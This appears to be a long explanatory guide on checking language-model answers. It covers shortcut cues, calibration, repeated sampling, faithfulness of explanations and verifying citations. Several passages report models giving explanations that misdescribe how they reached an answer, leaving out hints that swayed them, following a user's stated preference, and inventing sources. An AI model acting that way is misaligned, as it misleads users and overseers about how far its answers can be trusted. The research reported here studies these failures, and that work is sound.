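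A model that follows word overlap and one that always answers "entailment" would get the same results on HANS, because every pair in it has the overlap. ChatGLM3 seems to have always answered "entailment". With three examples in the prompt, it got 100% of the entailed pairs and 0% of the others right for all three kinds of overlap. It also scored 35.6% on the standard set, where always giving the same label would score about 33%. A low score on misleading items is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the model does well on ordinary ones.

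A model's size is not a reliable guide to how much it relies on shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues report that the larger Llama 2 models relied on shortcuts more than the smaller ones unless they wrote out their steps. Earlier work reviewed by Du and colleagues found instead that larger versions of the same model coped better with data that differed from their training data.

### Planted cues

With natural data, it's hard to know exactly how strong a cue was in training. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, avoided this by planting the cues themselves. In one experiment, they added the word "honestly" to comments labelled with one of four emotions. They never added it to neutral comments, but added it to a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all the excited ones. BERT, trained on these comments, got 91.4% right on a test with the same pattern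 and 20.3% on one with the pattern reversed. (Reversing a cue is harsher than removing it, because a model that trusts the cue then does worse than chance.)

Less obvious cues also worked. The researchers added a sentence saying the author was writing from a country or a city, and made countries more common in excited comments. Accuracy was 91.5% when the test comments followed this pattern and 33.7% when they reversed it. The test used countries and cities that didn't appear in training, so BERT must have learned to tell countries from cities. Searching the training data for suspicious words would not have revealed that cue.

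They also trained three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that greater size didn't ensure that a model resisted the cues. This matters most to people who fine-tune a model on their own records. For example, if a company happened to reject the polite complaints it received, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject complaints for being polite.

### Changed numbers in school problems

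Shortcuts can also affect problems that seem to call for calculation. A model might have seen a problem and its answer in training, or it might match the problem to a familiar type and apply the usual operations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study that preceded the one on long puzzles, turned 100 school problems from the popular GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Someone who can solve the original should be able to solve the new versions.

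Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing the numbers affected the average score more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The researchers suggested that some of the original problems had been in the training data, and argued that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

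Critics have questioned whether the drops are real, because a score based on only 100 original problems is imprecise. If a model gets 96 of them right, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the fall of OpenAI's o1-preview from 96% to 92.7% is weak evidence of a real drop. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, used the study as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the originals as exact. They now accept that their results are not statistically significant if that score is treated as an estimate, as the critics propose, though they don't think extensive testing of this kind adds much.

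Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models, using a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions of the problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of these models. Five of the eight showed no significant drop with any of four other prompt wordings. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, but these results leave little support for a general claim about language models.

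The original table may also contain mistakes. It gives Gemma 7B and its chat version the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have the same score on the new problems, although their scores on the original ones differ by 13 points. If someone copied the wrong figure for Gemma 7B, the largest drop in the table may not be real.

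### Irrelevant clauses

The same study found a much larger effect from adding a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

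| | New numbers only | New numbers and an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance. A likely cue is the number itself. School problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so a model that finds a use for every number will nearly always be right. For several models, it didn't help to put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt. (The researchers also tried adding clauses that do matter, and accuracy fell again, but this makes the chain of steps longer, so a shortcut isn't needed to explain it.)

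*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers a more charitable explanation, that the models treated the extra information as if it had been included for a reason. Since Apple hadn't released its problems, the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems, then used GPT-5.5 to remove any clause that a reasonable person might take into account. This left 117 problems. On these, adding the clauses lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance. On the unfiltered problems, accuracy had fallen about as much as in the Apple study.

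Some of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. In one, a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which probably changes his total. But the filter also removed a clause about the same bags holding 8 kilograms last season, which a careful reader would ignore when asked about this season. If GPT-5.5 is confused by the same clauses as the models being tested, it will label them ambiguous and remove the problems that would reveal a shortcut. A second filter, using Claude Opus, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and those problems also showed no clear drop. This helps, but the second filter has the same weakness. With 117 problems, a real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

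Ambiguity also can't explain all of Apple's examples. One asks how much Liam should pay now for some school supplies, gives today's prices, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90.

A comparison with neutral filler helps to separate the two explanations. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added three kinds of clause to the same problems. Filler without digits made no measurable difference to accuracy. Filler with a number in it lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the model wrote out its steps, and a clause that seemed relevant lowered it by about twice as much. The number in the filler did harm even though nothing suggested it should affect the answer, which supports the idea that the number is a cue. The further drop with seemingly relevant clauses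 could come from a shortcut, from ambiguity or from both.

The newer models seem to ignore clauses that are obviously irrelevant, so the original results shouldn't be applied to them. But a user who gets 185 when the correct answer is 190 has the wrong number whichever explanation is right. When a question contains several figures, the user can check the model's working to see whether each figure it used is relevant. It also helps to leave out irrelevant figures or label them as irrelevant.

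### Testing a judgement

The methods in these studies also work on a user's own questions. Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease and asks whether she can leave after twelve months. The lease allows this only if the landlord agrees in writing, and the model correctly answers that she needs the landlord's consent. The model may have relied on the clause or just given the answer that would be right for most leases.

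She can begin by deleting the clause and asking again in a new conversation. A model that depends on the lease should now reply that the lease doesn't cover the matter. If it still answers that she needs consent, it can produce that answer without the clause. This is the hypothesis-only test applied to a single question. Like that test, it shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the model used it when the clause was there. On a whole set of questions, the score without the relevant text is a baseline for the ordinary score. If the two are close, the ordinary score is no evidence that the model used the text, though they may be close because the questions are too hard. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset meant to be difficult for models, a model that saw both sentences did little better than one that saw only the hypothesis, and the researchers concluded that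 the questions were too hard for it.

Next, she can restore the clause and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the tenant's name or the street. If the answer changes, the cause may be the detail or chance, so she should also ask the original question several times to see how often the answer changes by itself. If the answer stays the same, she has ruled out only the details she changed. Users also have to be sure that a detail is irrelevant, which was the difficulty with the clauses in the school problems. A patient's name shouldn't affect a diagnosis, for example, but age often should.

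For a single answer, changing something that should matter is usually more informative. If she edits the clause so that the tenant may leave "with or without the landlord's consent", the answer should change to yes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the clause properly, however well it explained its first answer. A change to yes shows that the model responds to that part of the text, at least in that wording. She should then try a second wording, because the model might be reacting to a single word, as some did to "not".

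The same method works for medical questions. Suppose an exam question describes a man with crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm, and the model correctly picks a heart attack. The description is so familiar that a few words of it might be enough to produce the answer. If the question is rewritten so that the pain is sharp, gets worse when he breathes in and eases when he leans forward, the better answer is pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. A model that still picks a heart attack is probably relying on the familiar details that remain. A doctor should check the rewritten question, since a small change can make two answers defensible.

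A user can check the answer to a multiple-choice question by reordering the options. If the model didn't rely on a shortcut, it should choose the same option in its new position. Replacing the right option with "none of these" is a stricter test, because the model can no longer get the question right by matching a familiar phrase. Some models may avoid options like that, though, so a wrong answer on this test is weaker evidence of a shortcut than an answer that changes with the order.

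Order matters especially when a model grades by picking the better of two texts. Suppose someone has it compare 100 pairs of job applications, then swaps the order of each pair and asks again. If it picks a different applicant in 30 pairs, position or chance decided those, and it would be fairer to treat them as ties. In the other 70, the choice didn't depend on the order, but the grader could still have relied on another cue, such as length. Such cues can have a strong effect. The preference of Naboulsi's simple judge nearly disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. To test whether a grader favours length, someone can look at its choices on pairs of nearly equal length, or have it compare a text with a padded version that adds nothing new.

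Anyone who plans to use a model for many similar judgements should also measure its accuracy separately on cases where a likely cue misleads, using cases whose right answers are already known. A hospital that suspects a model of relying on the type of scanner could collect scans of healthy patients from the scanner used mostly for sick ones, and scans of sick patients from the other. Picking cases at random is inefficient because, if the cue misleads in one case in ten, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no such cases. If all 20 are chosen because the cue misleads, a model that follows only the cue will get every one wrong. A model that gets all 20 right probably has an error rate below about 14% on such cases.

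The test covers only cues that someone has thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find more. A language model reads the examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter, writing each one as a rule that a program can apply to every example. The method then edits texts to see whether the pattern changes a classifier's answers. Removing the examples that contain a known cue is risky because it can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two categories and becomes a cue for those.

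Repeating the question unchanged is a poor test for shortcuts, as it is for a step that a model reliably gets wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that a model can make errors caused by the cues behind them so consistently and confidently that hallucination detectors miss them.

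## Whether confidence, agreement and explanations show that an answer is right

Someone who has no independent way to check an answer can still ask the model how sure it is, repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, or ask how it reached the answer. These tests take little effort, but they all rely on the same model that may have made the mistake.

### Confidence stated in words

A model writes "I'm 90% sure" in the same way as any other text, one token at a time. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often that confidence is justified. This explains why the percentage could be wrong but doesn't show that the percentage must be wrong, because models also write the product of two four-digit numbers as text, and some of them nearly always get it right. Testing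 whether stated percentages are accurate requires comparing many of them with how often the answers were right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

If the model were perfectly calibrated, the first and last columns would match. This model is slightly underconfident when it states 50% and badly overconfident when it states 90%. Researchers often plot accuracy against stated confidence in a graph called a reliability curve, where points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026).

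The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.14.$$

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful. If this model had stated 64%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, the error would be zero, but nobody could use the figure to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score takes account of this. If $p_i$ is the stated probability for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then the score for $n$ answers is

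$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum if the model was 90% sure and 0.36 if it was 60% sure. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 no matter how many answers it gets right, and the model in the table also scores 0.25.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private. A quarter were calculations, a quarter were puzzles about moving objects, and a quarter asked for an exact word from a well-known book. The rest were questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered all the questions three times, giving a letter and a probability. One human volunteer with internet access also answered them, with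 a minute for each.

The last column of the next table, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows the score the model would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
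| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 scored much better than they would have by stating the same confidence for every answer, so their percentages help separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages were no better than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 50% every time, and it was one of the newest models in the test, so newer models are not necessarily well calibrated.

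The test may overstate how well the best models' confidence shows which answers are right. These models mostly stated 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess is right, on the questions nobody could answer, and nearly all the models did well on the calculations. A model can therefore score well by stating low confidence on the unanswerable questions and high confidence on the calculations, even if its confidence is no lower on the calculations it gets wrong.

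Small models' stated confidence is much less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If such a model says it is "95% sure", that is almost no evidence that its answer is correct.

### Token probabilities and post-training

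The probabilities a model gives its tokens are another measure of confidence. Chat products don't usually show them, but some developers let programmers see them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), some models got only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions right. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they gave their answers. Some models stated high confidence even when they spread their probability over several options.

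Token probabilities can also mislead, because they measure how likely a particular wording is. A model that almost always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each wording gets a lower probability than the answer itself. After a long chain of thought, the final answer's probability can instead be misleadingly high. Once a model has written that a sum comes to 678011, it will give a very high probability to repeating 678011 as its final answer, even if an error several lines earlier made that total wrong.

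Post-training can make these probabilities less accurate. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the first is right in 60% of such cases. If further training rewards only right answers, the model does best by always giving the first one. The probability of that answer then moves towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. This fits the OpenAI chart of GPT-4 mentioned earlier, which showed good calibration after pretraining. A 2024 study cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that training on people's ratings distorts a model's probabilities.

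This training may distort stated confidence less than token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a 2023 study in which models trained this way stated percentages that could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although still too high. The results for the ten-option questions show the opposite, so neither measure is reliably better.

A model may also contain better information about its accuracy than it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern of internal activity that tracked accuracy well and another that went with stated confidence. The two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that they point the same way. Adjusting the model's activity so that its stated confidence matched what the first pattern indicated improved calibration four-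 to sevenfold. Users can't make this adjustment, but the result suggests that a model's stated confidence is sometimes poor because the information doesn't reach the text, and that developers could improve it.

A user who regularly asks a model the same kind of question can build a calibration table like the one above. If 28 of 40 answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right, the user can reasonably treat "90%" as about 70%, give or take 14 points. The correction may not hold for other kinds of question, or after the developer updates the model.

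### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that varies for no good reason. In the paper's example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D.

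The simplest way to use this is self-consistency: ask the question several times and see what share of the answers agree with the most common one. The difficulty is that a model can give the same answer in different words, or a different answer in nearly the same words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, using a language model to decide. Then they calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the entropy is

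$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

Suppose someone asks ten times when a bridge opened. Seven answers give 1931, some as a bare number and some in a full sentence, two give 1932 and one gives 1928. The entropy is

$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and about 2.30 if no two did. If the user compared exact wordings and all ten differed, the result would be 2.30, which would suggest blind guessing even though seven of the answers gave the same date. Self-consistency is 70% here and would still be 70% if the other three answers had all been 1932, but the entropy would drop to 0.61 because the answers would include two different dates instead of three.

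Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions and ten samples per question. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 79% when answers were grouped by meaning and 69% when entropy was based on wording. Their main version also uses the model's token probabilities, but a version that only counts answers, as in the bridge example, did about as well. These models are now out of date, and the advantage of semantic entropy may be smaller for current ones, because another method, in which the model judged whether its own answer was true, improved with model size.

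The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British satellite service was launched, the model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method groups answers together only if each implies the other, and the year alone doesn't imply the full date, so it separated them and wrongly flagged the answer. Someone comparing the answers by eye would probably have seen that they agreed.

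Two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different events, so comparing longer texts requires an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people, split the biographies into 150 claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then checked whether new answers to those questions agreed with the claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each one was likely to be true. A user can do the same with the two or three claims that matter most.

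Each repeat should be in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. It should also use ordinary sampling, since at temperature zero the answers will mostly agree even if the model gives two dates nearly equal probability. Even then, a few repeats may not show all the variation.

### Errors that a model repeats

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time, because the answers will agree and their entropy will be close to zero. Sebastian Farquhar said of the entropy method in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

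Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model always gets the same 800 right, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 80, and guesses on the other 120, where it is right a quarter of the time. If the user asks each question once, 83% of the answers will be right. If the user asks each question ten times and accepts only unanimous answers, that will remove nearly all the guesses, and about 91% of the accepted answers will be right. Asking a hundred times would barely raise that share, because the 80 consistent errors would remain.

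*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* shows how ordinary patterns in the training text can cause such errors. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and other details, and trained small models on half of them. They linked surnames to these details and varied the strength of the link. At 0.9, at least nine in ten people had the detail that went with their surname. Some hallucination detectors, including one that used the model's internal activity, worked well when surnames were unrelated to the details, but most failed at 0.9.

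The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people they had never encountered. As the link got stronger, the models gave this reply less often and recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as ones with 100 million.

A proof for a simplified kind of model explains why detectors fail. Suppose 99% of the people with a certain surname in the training data were born in Russia. Any such model that generalises well will confidently answer "Russia" for a new person with that surname, so a detector that looks for low confidence will let the answer through. In the setting of the proof, that answer is right 99% of the time, but the confidence misleads when a user asks about one of the exceptions, or about a group in which exceptions are common, such as the children of emigrants.

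The researchers then gave four existing models, including GPT-5, factual questions from a public test. They couldn't directly measure how strongly the training text linked the names in a question to the names in an answer, so they used the share of Wikipedia articles in which both appeared. When that share was higher, the models were more confident and their answers agreed more often over ten runs. Answers that link closely associated names may also be right more often, so this result alone isn't worrying.

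The results for two smaller open models are better evidence. On the questions with the greatest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers couldn't run those detectors on GPT-5 because they had no access to its internals.

Agreement is therefore a weak check when the answer is what someone would guess from the names alone. Confidence and agreement also rose together in these tests, so 95% confidence and the same answer every time are not two independent signs that the answer is right.

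### How models describe their own methods

A language model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it got that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an example from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 = 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but its internal activity showed a different method. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn separately how to do it.

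In another test, the researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of a large number. The model's written answer described doing the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's internal activity. When they included a suggested answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, producing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the internal activity matched the written steps.

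The cosine result is weaker than the one for addition because the researchers' method captures only part of what happens in the model. They may have missed a cosine calculation that did take place, whereas for addition they found how the model got its answer. The model's explanation that it had carried the 1 sounded sensible and would have given a reader no reason to suspect that it had added the numbers another way.

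### Hints that a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it includes what led the model to its answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful chain should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, many of them at graduate level. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, the question's metadata, the automatic grading system or an answer key accessed without authorisation. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those with these hints.

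Young used two methods to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program counted any chain containing certain words, such as "the professor said", as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the program and panel |
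|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A single faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Nearly all the chains of thought acknowledged the professor's opinion if a mention was enough, but only about half presented it as something the answer relied on. In the others, the model might have mentioned the opinion and then appeared to reach the same answer independently.

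The rate also varied widely between models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, which would make the models look less faithful than they are. But Young's hints were more explicit than those in the earlier study he followed, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

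Final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the chains of thought did. A rougher test based on keywords found mentions in about 87.5% of the chains but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Many users see only the final answer, so they usually won't learn that a hint changed it.

Users often give hints. A patient who writes "my doctor thinks it's pericarditis, do you agree?" is giving one much like the professor's opinion, and asking a model to confirm what it wrote earlier is similar to the hint about an earlier answer. In Young's tests, hints moved the models to the wrong answer in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. It is better to leave the suspected answer out of the question or, if it is already in the conversation, to start a new conversation and ask again without it.

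### What checking the steps can establish

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful, because a reader can check its steps whether or not the model used them to reach its answer. For example, Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 describes carrying the 1, although the model got the answer another way. The explanation still proves the answer right. Six and nine make 15, and three and five plus the carried 1 make 9, so the sum is 95.

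This applies only to the answer in question. If Claude had used the school method, its explanation would be some reason to expect it to add longer numbers correctly too. It hadn't, so a correct explanation of one sum is little reason to expect the next to be right, and the user has to check that one too.

Checking the steps is also less effective for judgements, because the stated reasons rarely settle the question. Suppose a manager tells a model that he liked the first of two job applicants and asks which is better. The model picks the first because she has more experience and writes more clearly. Both reasons may be true, but the second applicant may have equally good points that the model left out. The model might have picked him if the manager hadn't stated a preference. Checking the two reasons wouldn't reveal this. The manager would have to ask again without stating a preference, or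 ask for the best case for each applicant and compare them.

An explanation can do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people judge the reliability of language models, reviews experiments on this. People relied less on wrong AI answers when an explanation made the answer easier to check, but not when it merely looked authoritative. Help from a language model generally made people better at verifying claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

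An explanation is therefore more useful when the user can check it. "I reviewed the contract carefully, and the notice period is three months" gives her nothing to check. If she asks for the clause number and exact words instead, she can find the clause in the contract and see whether it gives three months.

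## Checking an answer against something outside the model

A clause in the user's contract is an outside check because nothing the model writes can change it. Programs, web pages, other models and experts can also provide outside checks, but they establish different things. For example, a program can settle whether a calculation is correct, while an expert costs much more but can judge whether it was the right calculation to do.

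### Running code or a proof checker

Running code catches mistakes in carrying out a calculation, provided the model actually runs it and copies the result correctly. It doesn't catch mistakes in how the calculation was set up. If a model writes a program that adds sales tax to prices that already include it, the total will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model on puzzles where it combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. To make 44 from 4, 5 and 6, for example, it could answer 4 × (5 + 6). A calculator can show that a combination misses the target, but the model has to find one that works. A version trained on worked examples solved 26.4% of new puzzles on its first attempt without a calculator and 35.8% with one. The best version, also trained with rewards for right answers, solved 66.0% with a calculator.

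Checking a solution to one of these puzzles takes seconds, while finding one can take minutes, so the model saves work even if the user checks every answer. Checking the model's arithmetic on a column of figures means typing them into a spreadsheet, which would have produced the answer anyway, so asking the model first saves no work.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it catches invalid steps that a mathematician might overlook. Both the theorem and the proof have to be in a formal language such as Lean. If translation turns a claim about all whole numbers into a claim about some of them, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Translating a proof by hand can take longer than reading it. If the model does the translation, the user still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, which is usually much shorter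 than the proof.

### How much a search by the model helps

Most factual answers need to be checked against a source rather than with a program, and many models now search for sources themselves. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Search raised the models' accuracy at judging claims about these facts by 27 to 42 percentage points.

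Search also helps with harder questions, but leaves many errors. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held 950 conversations with each model they tested about law, research, medicine and programming, and asked for citations. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were hallucinations without search, and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They report that GPT-5 with search correctly answered 95.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

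In *WildSEEK* (2026), by contrast, turning search on made no meaningful difference to the factual accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of questions may explain the conflict. A model needs search to answer a question about a transfer that happened after its training, but search may add little when the model has already learned the answer.

Products built around search make errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites Magesh and colleagues' study of commercial legal research tools, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The tools answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time, although companies had marketed such tools as free of hallucinations. The tools may well have improved since then.

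*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. Not every significant problem was a false statement, and 20% of answers had major errors of accuracy, according to journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 37% of answers to BBC-specific questions had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study. All four assistants have changed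 since, so these figures are a poor guide to how often they go wrong today.

### Opening the cited source

A link in an answer may lead nowhere, or it may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents, none of them recent. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, and between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and so had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages that it missed. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But the paper tested only two such agents, and Google's invented 13.3% while OpenAI's invented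 3.5%, so the average is a poor guide to agents in general.

A program can easily find dead links. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, and report that the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. But by another count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's remaining links were probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify about a fifth of Claude's and GPT-5.1's links, often because websites block automated visits.

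A working link is weak evidence for the claim beside it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then used other models to judge whether each cited page supported the claim.

| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
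| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is probably too harsh. When a link followed several uncited sentences, the researchers assumed it was meant to support them all. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. And an unsupported claim may still be true. But *DeepTRACE* (2025) found similar rates, with 40% to 68% of citations accurate for AI search engines and 79% for the best deep research agent it tested.

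When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A long report with a hundred links may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer with three.

Users need to read the relevant passage of a cited paper, not just the title. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Two postgraduate students took around 10 hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, or about an hour per answer. This may still be quicker than finding and reading the papers unaided, but someone who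 already knows the field might save time by writing the answer without a model.

When a model's answer is out of date, opening the source it cites often shows this. Walters and colleagues asked for a source with each answer and found that 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers.

### Searching independently

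Opening the cited page doesn't help if the page is wrong or out of date. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It replied that he was and cited an old article on PayPal's website that named him as chief executive, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

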